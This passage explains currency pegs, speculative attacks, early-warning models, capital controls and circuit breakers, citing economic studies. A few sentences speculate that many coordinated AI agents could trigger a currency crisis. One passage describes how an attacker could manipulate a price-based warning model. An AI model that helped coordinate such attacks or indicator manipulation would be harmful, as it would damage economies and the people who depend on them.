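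The September outflow had begun with a rumour that the HKMA would suddenly move its guaranteed rate from 7.75 to 7.80. In November the HKMA announced that it would move the rate to 7.80 by 0.0001 a day over 500 days, starting in April 1999. Nobody could profit much from anticipating such a small step.

The peg has survived since. The Hong Kong Government's *Hong Kong 2006* describes later refinements that moved the weak limit to 7.85, creating the present band of 7.75 to 7.85. In May 2025 the currency rose to its strong limit, and the HKMA sold about HK$129 billion to hold it there. This left the banks with so much cash that overnight rates fell almost to zero. Investors then borrowed Hong Kong dollars cheaply and sold them to buy US assets. By late June this selling had pushed the currency to its weak limit, and the HKMA had to start buying it back.

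### How one large trader affects the others

In Morris and Shin's model, every trader is too small to matter alone. *Does One Soros Make a Difference?* (Corsetti, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2004) adds one trader who controls a share λ of the money available for an attack. As before, the peg breaks if the share of that money used to attack is at least θ. The paper sets the gain from a successful attack at 1 to keep the formulas short, so the threshold without a large trader is 1 − t.

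Suppose the large trader's information is far better than everyone else's. A small trader whose estimate is right at the threshold can then rely on the large one to join any attack that would succeed with its help. Only the behaviour of the other small traders remains uncertain, and any share of them from 0 to 100% is equally likely to sell. If that share is s, the peg breaks when

λ + (1 − λ) × s ≥ θ.

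At the threshold, the chance of this must equal the cost t, which gives

θ* = λ + (1 − λ) × (1 − t) = 1 − t + λt.

If the small traders are better informed than the large trader, they can't rely on it in this way, and its presence matters less. The table shows both cases for a cost of 0.4, when both sides have very precise information but one side's is much more precise than the other's.

| Large trader's share of the money | Threshold if it is better informed | Threshold if it is worse informed |
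|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.67 |

A large, well-informed trader thus makes stronger pegs vulnerable, mainly because smaller traders become more willing to sell. The formula also implies that this trader matters most when attacking is expensive. If t is 0.03, a trader with 20% of the money raises the threshold by less than 0.01. If the central bank has raised interest rates until t is 0.7, the same trader raises the threshold from 0.30 to 0.44, which offsets part of the effect of the higher rates.

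In this version, everyone moves at the same time. When the large trader moves first and the others can see its position, Corsetti and colleagues find that its influence is much greater, because its sale also reveals what it knows. A fund would therefore prefer to build its position in secret and reveal it afterwards. The paper opens with the public quarrel between Soros and Malaysia's prime minister during the Asian crisis, but the large trader could also be a coalition of small traders who pool their money and information. Many agents running on the same AI model and sharing information might come close to this.

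### What hedge funds did in 1997 and 1998

Researchers could not observe most hedge funds' currency positions, so Brown, Goetzmann and Park (2000), in *Hedge Funds and the Asian Currency Crisis of 1997*, inferred them from the funds' returns. If a fund tends to gain when the Malaysian ringgit falls, for example, it is probably short of ringgit or of currencies that move with it. The estimated positions changed greatly over four years, but the changes did not coincide with moves in exchange rates. Neither the positions nor the funds' profits were unusual during the crash. Brown and his co-authors found no evidence that Soros or any other hedge fund manager had caused it.

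This is useful evidence against the simplest accusations, but the method could easily miss a position that a fund opened and closed within a few weeks. It also leaves out banks, whose trading desks often made the same bets. The Forum's investigators were sceptical of such estimates for both reasons.

*Hedge Funds and Financial Market Dynamics* (Jansen, Mathieson and colleagues, 1998), an IMF study whose authors included Barry Eichengreen, drew on interviews with market participants and concluded that hedge funds had moved later than most other investors in Asia. This fits the order of events in Thailand, where local companies were already buying dollars when hedge funds took most of their positions in mid-May 1997. Market participants said the baht was the only Asian currency against which the funds had collectively taken large positions that year. The Forum's report summarises an unnamed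 study, almost certainly the IMF study, which found that hedge funds had led other investors in the 1992 attacks on European pegs, though in response to weak fundamentals.

The Financial Stability Forum sent investigators to six economies that had come under pressure in 1998: Hong Kong, Australia, New Zealand, Singapore, Malaysia and South Africa. They interviewed officials and bankers there and met hedge fund managers in New York. In Hong Kong, market participants put the short positions of hedge funds and bank trading desks at more than US$10 billion, or 6% of annual output. Local people had not joined in. Households kept about 57% of their deposits in Hong Kong dollars, and many companies trusted the peg enough to profit from the high interest rates.

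In Australia, some market participants said that a few funds had spread rumours of a coming attack and sold heavily when trading was thin. Exporters who normally bought Australian dollars held off buying, and some began to sell. This is close to what Corsetti and colleagues' model predicts when a large trader makes its position known. But Australia's currency floated, so the funds could not count on a central bank to buy at a fixed price.

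The investigators agreed that large, concentrated positions could materially affect markets of this size, but disagreed about whether such positions had destabilised the economies in 1998. Several thought the funds had been a significant source of pressure in their own right. Others thought the evidence was too weak, since Russia's default, the falling yen and the Asian recession would have caused turmoil anyway. The group could not decide whether anyone had manipulated prices. Its members included officials from the HKMA, Australia's central bank, the United States and Britain, whose governments had different interests in the findings.

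Much of the conflict between the studies comes from the periods they cover. The two that largely cleared hedge funds of blame covered 1997, when local companies and foreign banks had urgent reasons of their own to sell. By 1998 the funds were attacking economies with stronger fundamentals and, at least in Hong Kong, less local selling. The studies also had different aims. Brown and his co-authors looked for signs that hedge funds had caused a crash, while the Forum asked whether funds and bank desks had made existing pressure worse. A fund that followed other sellers in Bangkok could still have been large enough to move interest rates in Hong Kong a year later.

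The Forum did not recommend direct regulation of hedge funds but left the question open for a later review (Financial Stability Forum, 2002). It did recommend closer supervision of the banks that lent to them, guidelines for currency trading and more public disclosure by the funds. Public disclosure could backfire in the case Corsetti and colleagues describe, by showing smaller traders that a large one has begun to attack. Confidential reports to regulators would avoid this. Hong Kong had no reporting requirement for large index futures positions in August 1998.

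## Early-warning systems for currency crises

Financial markets gave little warning of the crises in Mexico and Asia. *The Challenges of Predicting Economic Crises*, by the IMF economists Berg and Pattillo (2000), notes that currency traders did not raise their expectations of a devaluation in the months before the Mexican and Thai pegs broke. Credit ratings for the Asian countries were generally improving until at least the beginning of 1997. Economists therefore tried to build early-warning systems, which are statistical methods that signal when a crisis has become more likely within a set period. Governments can use these systems to repair a peg in time, but traders can also use them to choose which peg to attack.

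### The signals method

The best-known method comes from *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, 1998), which looks for economic figures that behave unusually in the two years before a crisis. It measures the pressure on a currency each month with an index that averages the percentage falls in the exchange rate and in reserves, and it counts a crisis when the index is more than three standard deviations above its mean. This definition can include an attack that a central bank defeats by selling reserves, but it may miss one that the bank defeats mainly with high interest rates, as Hong Kong did in October 1997.

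They then tested 15 monthly indicators, including exports, reserves, share prices and bank lending. Each indicator has a threshold, set as a percentile of the country's own history. With a threshold at the 80th percentile, for example, credit growth gives a signal whenever it is in the highest fifth of that country's record. The percentile is the same for every country, so credit must grow faster to give a signal in a country where it usually grows fast. A signal is good if a crisis follows within 24 months and false if none does.

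Suppose an indicator covers 100 country-years, 10 of which come just before a crisis.

| | Crisis follows | No crisis follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 7 | 18 | 25 |
| No alarm | 3 | 72 | 75 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The noise-to-signal ratio compares how often the alarm sounds in calm years with how often it sounds before a crisis:

(18 / 90) ÷ (7 / 10) = 0.20 ÷ 0.70 = 0.29.

A ratio of 0.29 is good, since an indicator that sounded alarms at random would have a ratio of 1. Yet only 7 of the 25 alarms, or 28%, are followed by a crisis, because calm years are nine times as common as years before a crisis. The alarm is still informative, since a crisis follows only 4% of years without an alarm.

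Kaminsky and colleagues choose the threshold with the lowest ratio, which can favour thresholds that seldom trigger an alarm. A stricter threshold might catch two of the ten crises and give two false alarms. Its ratio would be 0.11 and half its alarms would be right, but it would miss eight crises. Central Banking's *Bar should be lowered for early warnings on currency crises* describes the work of Fabio Comelli, an IMF economist who prefers to catch more crises even if that means more false alarms. That makes sense if the response is cheap, such as arranging a credit line, but less so if the government would have to devalue.

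Berg and Pattillo recalculated the ratios for 23 countries from 1970 to April 1995. The last column shows how much higher the chance of a crisis within 24 months was after a signal than in an average month.

| Indicator | Noise-to-signal ratio | Change in chance of crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Real exchange rate compared with its trend | 0.25 | +29 points |
| Growth of money supply relative to reserves | 0.39 | +17 points |
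| Change in reserves | 0.44 | +15 points |
| Export growth | 0.60 | +9 points |
| Growth of domestic credit relative to output | 0.78 | +4 points |
| Change in share prices | 1.59 | −6 points |

The real exchange rate was by far the best indicator of a currency crisis. It adjusts for differences in inflation, so it shows whether a country's goods have become expensive abroad. Growth in domestic credit, which determines when the attack happens in Krugman's 1979 model, was a weak indicator.

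Kaminsky later combined the indicators by adding up those that were giving a signal, each weighted by the inverse of its noise-to-signal ratio. The real exchange rate thus counts for 4 and exports for about 1.7. She turned the total into a probability by checking how often a crisis had followed similar totals.

### The test on the Asian crisis

A method can fit past crises closely because researchers have tried many indicators and kept the ones that worked. In *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, Berg and Pattillo (1999) therefore tested how well the method would have predicted the Asian crisis from data available beforehand. They set the thresholds with data up to April 1995, because a user in April 1997 could not yet know whether later signals would be followed by a crisis within two years.

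The test covered 460 monthly observations from May 1995 to December 1997, and 122 of them fell within the two years before a crisis. If an estimated probability above 25% counts as an alarm, the system raised an alarm in 25% of those 122 months, and 63% of all its alarms were false. A crisis followed within two years after 37% of the alarms and after 24% of the months without an alarm. With the cutoff at 50%, the system raised an alarm in only 4% of the 122 months. It did better than guessing, but not well enough for a finance minister to rely on it.

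The system was somewhat better at ranking countries by how badly the 1997 crisis would affect them. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.54, but the system placed Thailand 16th and Indonesia 18th of the 23 countries, although Thailand's crisis was the most severe and Indonesia's the third most severe. It rated the Philippines and Brazil as most at risk. Adding the current account and the level of money relative to reserves as indicators moved Thailand up to seventh.

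Berg and Pattillo also tested two regression methods, which estimate the effects of several indicators together. One, by Frankel and Rose, used annual data from more than 100 developing countries to estimate the probability of a currency crash, defined as a fall of at least 25% that was also much larger than the previous year's. Its predictions explained 11% of the differences in the countries' 1997 rankings, too little to distinguish from chance.

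Sachs, Tornell and Velasco studied which countries suffered after Mexico's crisis of December 1994. They argued that an overvalued currency or a lending boom was dangerous mainly where reserves were low. Their equation explained 69% of the differences in how much countries suffered in 1995, but the best version that Berg and Pattillo tried explained only 5% in 1997. The original equation had seven coefficients and data from just 20 countries, so much of its early success probably came from fitting chance features of that one episode.

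IMF staff began tracking several models in real time in 1999. *Assessing Early Warning Systems* (Berg, Borensztein and Pattillo, 2005) reports that one of two long-horizon models did well compared with guesswork, credit ratings and private analysts' risk scores. The evidence on the other was unclear, and two private models with horizons of only a few months generally did badly. Borensztein said at an IMF forum in 2001 that the models also did much better than interest rate spreads. He didn't take this as proof that markets were inefficient, since spreads reflect other risks too.

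### Why false alarms can still be profitable

At the same forum, Peter Garber, who had helped simplify Krugman's model, described Deutsche Bank's "Alarm Clock", a private model that estimated the chance of a large currency fall within a month in 19 emerging markets. The bank set the probability at which a client should sell at the level that would have earned the most in past data. For falls of 10% or more, this cutoff was a probability of about 2.1%, close to the 3.2% at which the one-way bet against the peso broke even.

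In its first 20 months or so of live use, the model issued 48 alarms for falls of that size, but only six such falls occurred, so at least 42 alarms were false. Garber still considered the performance reasonably good, because trading on the signals would have earned roughly as much as in the data used to build the model. A system can be useful to attackers long before it is accurate enough for defenders, because a speculator loses little on a false alarm and gains a lot on a correct one, whereas a government that raises interest rates after every alarm hurts its own borrowers each time.

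Kristin Forbes, then at the US Treasury, compared this model with those of Goldman Sachs and Credit Suisse First Boston for 16 countries between January and October 2001. The three models did not all rank the same country as the most vulnerable in any month. In May, every pair of models was negatively correlated. All three showed lower risk in October than in August, although the attacks of 11 September had worsened the outlook for most of these economies. Forbes explained that many of the currencies had already fallen, which made another fall less likely. The models predicted depreciations, which may be a healthy adjustment for a country with a floating currency.

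### A 1999 model tested on 2008

Bussière (2013), in *In Defense of Early Warning Signals*, tried a stricter kind of test. He and Christian Mulder had published a simple equation in 1999, and he applied it without any changes to the last four months of 2008, after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed:

crisis index = −20.78 + 0.38 × *a* + 0.28 × *d* + 1.67 × *c*.

Here *a* is the percentage rise in the real exchange rate over the previous four years, *d* is short-term foreign debt as a percentage of reserves, and *c* is the current-account deficit as a percentage of output. Hungary's short-term debt was 102% of its reserves, which added about 29 points to its predicted index. Its deficit of 5.4% added another 9.

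Across 19 countries, the correlation between the predicted and actual indices was about 0.6. The equation correctly ranked Brazil third, and it ranked Poland, which had the worst crisis, fourth. But it ranked Russia, which had the second-worst, 16th. For most countries, it also predicted a milder crisis than the one that occurred, probably because it couldn't account for a worldwide panic.

Bussière found these results very encouraging, although the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.42, lower than the 0.54 that Berg and Pattillo had called a mixed success. The comparison is rough because the samples and crisis measures differ, but it suggests that the dispute is partly about how much accuracy to expect. Other tests on 2008 also gave conflicting results. Rose and Spiegel could not link the commonly cited causes to the pattern of crises across 107 countries, while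 Frankel and Saravelos concluded that warning models had done well. Bussière suspected that Rose and Spiegel had found so little because they combined currency falls, share prices, credit ratings and output in a single measure.

### What the IMF built

In May 2001 the IMF began a quarterly assessment of emerging markets that combined its warning models with economic forecasts and the judgement of staff who knew each country. GAO's *International Financial Crises* (2003), a review by the US Congress's audit office, criticised the assessment for relying on tools that had missed earlier crises or raised many false alarms. The IMF answered that the auditors had exaggerated the role of the models. Borensztein had likewise described the models as a first step in deciding which countries staff should examine more closely.

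*Anticipating the Next Crisis* (Ghosh, Ostry and Tamirisa, 2009) explains a crisis as a specific trigger acting on an underlying vulnerability. Nobody can predict the trigger, and therefore the crisis, which makes it hard to persuade politicians to take costly precautions. After the 2008 crisis, the IMF added an Early Warning Exercise, conducted with the Financial Stability Board, the successor to the Financial Stability Forum that had investigated hedge funds. The IMF's *Forewarned Is Forearmed* (2010) describes the exercise's purpose as identifying unlikely but very damaging risks, how officials would recognise them, and what policies they would require.

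Unpredictable triggers are less of a problem for an attacker than for a forecaster, because a large fund, or many AI agents acting together, could trigger a crisis by selling the currency. They would mainly need to know which countries are vulnerable, and early-warning models are better at identifying those countries than at predicting when a crisis will start.

### Disclosure after Mexico and Thailand

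Warning systems depend on the figures that governments publish. According to GAO, one of the main reasons cited for Mexico's crisis was a lack of timely and reliable public data. In 1996 the IMF began setting standards for the economic statistics countries should release. Published reserves were still an inadequate guide the following year, when Thailand's central bank hid its losses in forward contracts.

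In 1999 the IMF added a template for reporting reserves that also covers a central bank's forward commitments. Under this template, when Thailand announced its reserves, it would also have had to show the dollars it had promised to deliver.

Starting in 1999, the IMF and the World Bank also assessed countries' financial sectors and compliance with 12 international standards. Participation was voluntary, and by 2003 neither China nor Thailand had completed these assessments. Some investors told GAO that the published reports were out of date and too dense to use. GAO recommended that the IMF consider making participation mandatory.

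### Can machines learn from rare crises?

Machine-learning methods can find combinations of indicators that researchers would not have thought to test. *Toward robust early-warning models* (2015) sets out a fair way to compare them with older statistical methods, by fitting every method to the same data and testing its predictions on the same later events. The paper also notes that researchers had not checked whether an estimated probability might cross its alarm threshold through sampling error alone.

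More flexible methods have not always predicted better. For banking crises, ordinary logit models, which turn a weighted sum of indicators into a probability, use the available data fairly efficiently. They would have predicted the 2007–08 crisis in many countries, and machine learning has not improved on them much.

Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, doubt that better algorithms can reliably predict crises. A typical rich country has a systemic financial crisis in only one year out of 43, so algorithms have little data to learn from. Each crisis also differs in its details, and analysts only find out afterwards which data mattered. The 2008 crisis, for example, came mainly through complex securities that banks had made from risky American mortgages. Someone monitoring every possible channel beforehand would have faced an enormous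 number of false alarms.

When crises are rarer, a larger share of alarms are false, even if the noise-to-signal ratio stays the same. If only one year in 43 came before a crisis, about 8% of the alarms in the earlier example would be correct, instead of 28%.

This objection is weaker for currency crises, which are more common. The 23 countries in Berg and Pattillo's sample had 70 of them in about 25 years, or roughly one per country every eight years. Borensztein answered another objection, that every crisis is different, by comparing a warning model to a thermometer, which detects a fever whatever the illness. Mexico's trouble came from dollar-linked debt and Asia's more from banks and companies, but low reserves relative to short-term debt were a sign of danger in both. Bussière's results for 2008 give this some support, although the model was not very reliable, since it ranked Russia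 16th out of 19.

In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) acknowledge studies from 2021 to 2024 in which machine learning predicted financial crises more accurately. They doubt that this advantage extends to crises with new features, and still expect AI to be of little help in predicting or preventing crises. One reason, which applies directly to pegs, is that policymakers like to keep their intentions vague, are replaced over time, and may not know what they will do until a crisis comes. A dataset cannot include decisions they have not yet made, such as how long Sweden would defend the krona in 1992.

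Large language models are harder to test than the older systems. Researchers cannot fairly test a model on the Asian crisis if its training data includes histories of that crisis, so they have to wait for crises that occur after the data ends. But an LLM agent does not have to learn from the frequency of past crises. It could search many countries' accounts for contradictions like the one between Thailand's interventions and its reserves, even if no earlier crisis had involved them.

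### When a warning changes the outcome

A published warning may cause the crisis it predicts if traders read it and sell, or prevent it if the government acts in time. The second possibility leads to what Bussière calls an "impossibility theorem", that a warning system cannot both predict crises correctly and help governments avoid them.

A warning that helps a government prevent a crisis would therefore count as a false alarm. In the earlier example, 7 of the 25 alarms were right. If governments had responded and prevented four of those seven crises, only 3 of the 25 alarms would have preceded a crisis, and the measured accuracy would have fallen from 28% to 12%. Some of the false alarms in real tests may have been warnings of crises that governments avoided, although nobody can tell how many.

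Bussière doubts that either effect is strong. Governments often ignore warnings because the remedies are immediately expensive and unpopular, while voters never see the crisis that was avoided. Traders may ignore them as well. Garber said that large trades followed "a very convincing story and not ... a machine", and that some of his bank's clients took no interest in its probabilities. He said this in 2001, when people had to decide on the trades, but a program could trade automatically on an estimated probability without a convincing story.

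Keeping official warnings secret would prevent traders from reacting to them, but the warnings can leak. Outsiders can also rebuild models that use public data, as Berg and Pattillo did with three. An LLM agent that can write and run code could do this with little effort. Bussière suggests publishing results often, so that traders and governments adjust a little each time a country's position worsens. Hong Kong used a similar approach when it moved its guaranteed exchange rate in 500 tiny daily steps.

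Publishing warnings frequently works best if it starts while the peg is strong. If the first warning comes when the peg is already vulnerable, it may give traders the signal they need to sell together. The disagreement among models that troubled Forbes offers some protection, because traders who follow different models do not all receive an alarm on the same day. The peg would lose this protection if they all adopted the same good model.

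### Managing the indicators

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. A government that knows which figures investors watch can improve those figures without making its peg safer. Suppose it has $30 billion of reserves and the country owes $30 billion in short-term foreign debt. If the government borrows another $10 billion for a few months and adds it to its reserves, they rise by a third, and an indicator based only on reserves looks much better. But short-term debt has also risen to $40 billion, so the country is no better able to repay its lenders if they all ask for their money.

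This would not mislead a system that uses the ratio of debt to reserves. That is one reason to combine several indicators. Even under the reserves template, a government could arrange its transactions so that its position looks better on the reporting date than during the rest of the month.

Some governments respond to warning models by reducing their risk. Many emerging economies built up large reserves during the 2000s, and Bussière thinks lessons from the models may have contributed. Past data would then overstate the risk for these countries. Berg and Pattillo also warned of the opposite danger, that traders who all watch one figure could attack a currency when that figure worsens, even if it had not mattered before.

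An attacker can also manipulate indicators, particularly those based on market prices. Deutsche Bank's model used the previous month's change in share prices to estimate the risk of a currency fall. Someone who had already sold the currency short could sell shares to push the estimate above the cutoff, and clients who followed the model would then sell the currency too. There is no evidence that anyone did this, but the funds in Hong Kong had shown that traders could attack the currency and stock markets together. Exports and the current account are much harder for a trader to move, but the figures are published weeks or months late. A system that relied on them would therefore be safer from manipulation but slower to detect an attack.

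## Trading halts, capital controls and emergency credit

Once traders start selling a pegged currency, the authorities can raise interest rates or impose capital controls to make the selling more expensive, halt trading to slow it down, or borrow from abroad to buy more of the currency. Traders may take any of these steps as a sign that the peg is in trouble.

### How high interest rates would have to go

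Suppose traders see an even chance that a currency will fall by 15% tomorrow. Selling it today gains them 7.5% on average, so borrowing it overnight has to cost at least 7.5% to deter them. That is an annual rate of about 2,700%, without compounding. Sweden's 500% rate in 1992 was about 1.4% a day, which would deter only traders who put the chance of such a fall the next day below about 9%.

The required rate depends heavily on how soon traders expect the fall.

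| Even chance of a 15% fall within | Annual interest rate that deters sellers |
|---|---|
| a day | about 2,700% |
| a week | 390% |
| a month | 90% |
| a year | 7.5% |

By raising interest rates, a central bank can therefore discourage traders who expect a devaluation some time next year, but can hardly discourage those who expect one this week. The rate needed is even higher with compound interest. Drazen (2003), in *Interest Rate Defense against Speculative Attack as a Signal*, calculates that an expected overnight fall of 0.5% calls for a rate of more than 500% a year.

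Raising interest rates costs currency sellers little per day, so it is hard to explain why this defence ever works. Hong Kong's overnight rate of almost 300% in October 1997 cost sellers about 0.8% a day, yet the selling eased within days. Drazen argues that traders learn something about the government when it raises rates.

Suppose traders don't know how much economic pain a government will accept to keep its peg, and think that any level from 0 to 10 is equally likely. Defending the peg this week causes pain of 4. A government whose limit is below 4 would give up, so traders put the chance of a devaluation at 40%. If the peg survives, they know that the limit is at least 4, and an equally severe attack next month has no chance of success. An attack that causes pain of 6 now has a 2 in 6 chance, or 33%, down from 60% before. A few days of high interest rates can therefore protect a peg long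 after the rates have come down. But this works only if the pressure is temporary. If the economy keeps getting worse, the pain eventually exceeds any limit. Drazen considers Britain's defence in the early 1990s a waste for this reason.

Raising interest rates can also reveal weakness. A government could instead defend its peg by borrowing foreign currency to buy its own. This costs little if the peg holds, because the government can recover the foreign currency it spent, as France did in 1992. If the peg breaks, the government has to repay the loan with a currency that has lost value. A government that is short of reserves and fears the peg will break will therefore prefer to raise rates, and traders who understand this will take a rate rise as a sign that reserves are low.

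The evidence is mixed, as this account predicts. Drazen cites Kraay, who studied more than 300 attacks and found that high interest rates were neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent a devaluation. Drazen and Stefan Hubrich examined exchange-rate forecasts from the 1992–93 European crisis and from Brazil in 1994–98. When overnight interest rates rose, forecasters tended to expect a stronger currency in the short term but a weaker one a year later. Very large increases had little more effect than moderate ones. Drazen accepts that some of these results also fit other explanations, such as the damage high interest rates do to the economy.

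### Malaysia closes the exits

Capital controls can stop traders from obtaining the currency they want to sell, however much interest they are willing to pay. Malaysia stopped defending the ringgit in July 1997, but a year later traders were still betting that it would fall further, mostly through banks in Singapore. *Did the Malaysian Capital Controls Work?* (Kaplan and Rodrik, 2002) reports that these banks offered 20–40% interest on ringgit deposits, compared with about 11% in Malaysia, and used the deposits to finance short positions. Money moved from Malaysian banks to Singapore, so companies in Malaysia struggled to borrow.

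On 1 September 1998 the Malaysian government required all sales of ringgit assets to go through authorised firms in Malaysia and ordered holders of ringgit abroad to bring them home. It also barred foreigners from taking their investments out for a year, though it exempted trade payments and long-term investment by foreign companies. It then pegged the ringgit at 3.80 to the dollar and cut interest rates. The following February it replaced the ban on withdrawals with an exit tax.

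Malaysia's controls stopped the offshore selling. Interest rates fell, the new peg held, and no black market in dollars appeared. *Stopping Hot Money* (Edison and Reinhart, 1999) used daily data to compare controls in Brazil, Malaysia, Spain and Thailand. According to Kaplan and Rodrik, only Malaysia's controls clearly lowered interest rates and steadied the currency, perhaps because they covered more kinds of transaction.

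Economists still disagree about whether the controls helped Malaysia recover. Korea and Thailand recovered at about the same time without them. Kaplan and Rodrik object that those two countries had turned to the IMF many months before Malaysia imposed controls in September 1998, so their IMF programs were already working by then. Kaplan and Rodrik instead compare Malaysia's first year under controls with Korea's first year after turning to the IMF, and this choice of dates changes most of the results.

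| Malaysia compared with Korea | First year after each country acted | Same calendar months |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of industrial output | 5.2 points higher | 16.7 points lower |
| Manufacturing employment | 19% higher | 18% higher |
| Interest rates | 3.9 points lower | 4.9 points higher |
| Inflation | 1.8 points lower | 2.4 points higher |

Dornbusch (2002) argues in *Malaysia's Crisis* that Malaysia was no longer in acute trouble when it imposed capital controls. In his data, offshore ringgit interest rates had fallen to about 10% in August, then rose to 28% on the day the controls began. He adds that the US Federal Reserve soon cut interest rates, which helped every country in the region, and that Malaysia had started from a stronger position, with short-term foreign debt at 41% of reserves in 1996, compared with 193% in Korea.

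Kaplan and Rodrik tried to account for US interest rates and for money returning to the region. They also point out that Malaysian output was already shrinking faster than Korea's ever did. But their comparison covers very few countries, and it assumes that Malaysia would otherwise have needed the IMF. The evidence that the controls closed the offshore market is much stronger than the evidence that they sped up the recovery.

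Malaysia also fixed its currency after a long fall, at a rate the IMF later called competitive, so its experience is weak evidence on whether controls could save an overvalued peg. The controls also had political drawbacks. The prime minister dismissed his finance minister and rival, Anwar Ibrahim, the day after they began, and the Malaysian economist Jomo argued that the government used their protection to rescue businesses close to it.

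### Chile's charge on short loans

Chile put its controls on money coming in. From June 1991, anyone who borrowed abroad had to deposit 20% of the loan at the central bank, where it earned no interest. In 1992 the central bank raised the share to 30% and kept the deposit for a year, even if the loan lasted only a month.

Suppose a company borrows $100 at 6% a year. It pays $1.80 in interest on the $30 it has to deposit, and it can use only the other $70. The deposit therefore adds about 2.6% to the cost of the usable money. If the loan runs for *k* months, the extra annual cost is roughly

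6% × (0.30 / 0.70) × (12 / *k*).

| Length of loan | Extra cost per year |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 31% |
| 3 months | 10% |
| 1 year | 2.6% |
| 5 years | 0.5% |

The rule made very short loans unattractive but hardly affected long ones. De Gregorio, Edwards and Valdés (2000), in *Controls on Capital Inflows*, describe "a war of sorts" between borrowers who found loopholes and officials who closed them. For example, borrowers could make the deposit in yen, on which they gave up less interest, until the central bank required dollars in 1995.

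Short-term debt fell from 19% of Chile's foreign debt in the early 1990s to 5% in 1997, although borrowers may have relabelled some of it. De Gregorio and his co-authors found no effect on the real exchange rate and no lasting effect on the gap between Chilean and foreign interest rates. *The Chilean-Style of Capital Controls*, by contrast, concludes that, despite evasion, the rule also reduced the volume of inflows and gave the central bank more freedom to set interest rates.

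Longer loans are the most useful of these results for defending a peg. A rule like Chile's would have made Thailand's short-term debts expensive to build up, but it has to be in force during the boom, because once a crisis starts the country needs all the dollars it can get. Chile cut the deposit to 10% in June 1998, when the peso was under pressure, and to zero that September.

### Halting the stock market

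US stock exchanges introduced circuit breakers, or automatic trading halts, after 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index of leading shares fell by 22.6% in a day. An exchange can halt trading because orders pass through its systems, and US exchanges agreed to halt together. Currency trading is harder to stop because it has no central exchange. Banks in many countries deal directly with one another, so trading can continue abroad when a government closes its own market. Malaysia had to bring ringgit held abroad back into the country before it could control who sold them.

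The first US rules paused trading for an hour if the Dow fell by 250 points, which was then about 12%, and for two hours if it fell by 400. Exchanges later shortened the pauses and raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points, but share prices had risen faster, so by October 1997 a 350-point fall was only 4.5%. On 27 October 1997 the exchanges halted trading for half an hour at that level. When trading resumed, the index fell another 200 points in 24 minutes, and the exchanges closed for the day. Regulators noted that the market had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945, and the exchanges soon raised the lowest trigger to 10%.

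The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 did not trigger a market-wide halt because the threshold was too high. The Dow fell by about 9% and recovered within minutes, and some shares briefly traded for one cent. Regulators responded by giving each share a price band that moves with its recent price. Trading in a share pauses if its price stays at the edge of the band. Exchanges also lowered the market-wide triggers to falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in the S&P 500, a broader index than the Dow. The first two triggers halt trading for 15 minutes, and the third halts it for the rest of the day.

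The 7% trigger stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by US exchanges with advisers from large trading firms, concludes that the halts calmed the market without doing harm. Prices fluctuated less after trading resumed, and every S&P 500 stock was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt.

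The exchanges were judging their own rule, and nobody can observe the same days without halts. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* addresses this by comparing changes across groups of trades. Volatility and trading costs rose just after the market reopened, but people also bought more of the worst-hit shares. The paper's overall assessment, like the exchanges', is favourable. In an interview with MIT Sloan, the finance professor Hui Chen asked whether the market had needed to pause so often when it was absorbing "a major fundamental shock".

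### The magnet effect

Suppose an investor has borrowed money to buy shares and plans to sell some if prices fall much further. A trading halt would prevent the sale just when the lender might demand repayment. If prices are close to the level that triggers a halt, it is safer to sell now. When many investors think this way, their selling causes the halt they feared. Economists call this the magnet effect.

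*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compares a model market with and without a circuit breaker. In the market with the breaker, prices swing more widely as they approach the trigger, large falls become more likely and trading surges, which makes a halt more likely. A halt hurts investors who need to pass on risk, but it can help if much of the trading is irrational speculation.

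In January 2016 China's exchanges began to halt trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both triggers on 4 January and again on 7 January, and the authorities then suspended the rule. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts added to volatility and delayed the adjustment of prices to new information.

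The pull may also affect buyers. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a few shares that rose to their daily price ceilings while the wider market was collapsing. On one measure, the pull of those ceilings was six times as strong when the index came within 3% of a market-wide halt. The exact figure is unreliable because there were so few shares.

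Evidence from the United States in 2020 is against the magnet effect. Researchers at the World Federation of Exchanges (WFE), an industry body, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts. The MWCB Working Group also rejects the effect at 7% and 13%, partly because the index kept falling after each halt at 7% but never reached 13%. This is a weak argument, since a fall beyond 7% doesn't show why people sold before the index reached 7%. On 16 March the market hit the trigger one second after opening, so there was hardly any time for a rush during regular trading.

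The spacing of the triggers may explain part of the difference between the countries.

| | First trigger | Next trigger | Length of the next halt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, October 1997 | 4.5% | about 7% | rest of the day | hit both within an hour |
| China, January 2016 | 5% | 7% | rest of the day | hit both on two days |
| US, March 2020 | 7% | 13% | 15 minutes | hit only the first, on four days |

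After the first halt in 1997 and in 2016, investors knew that another fall of two or three percentage points would stop trading until the next day at the earliest. In 2020, the next halt was six points away and would last only 15 minutes. Some US observers of the 1997 halts also thought that the closeness of the triggers had encouraged selling. Three episodes cannot settle whether it does, particularly since individual investors dominate China's market. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* suggests halting trading when volatility, rather than the price, reaches a set level. In its model, this weakens the magnet effect, presumably because investors are no longer trying to sell before the price reaches a fixed level.

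### Credit from abroad

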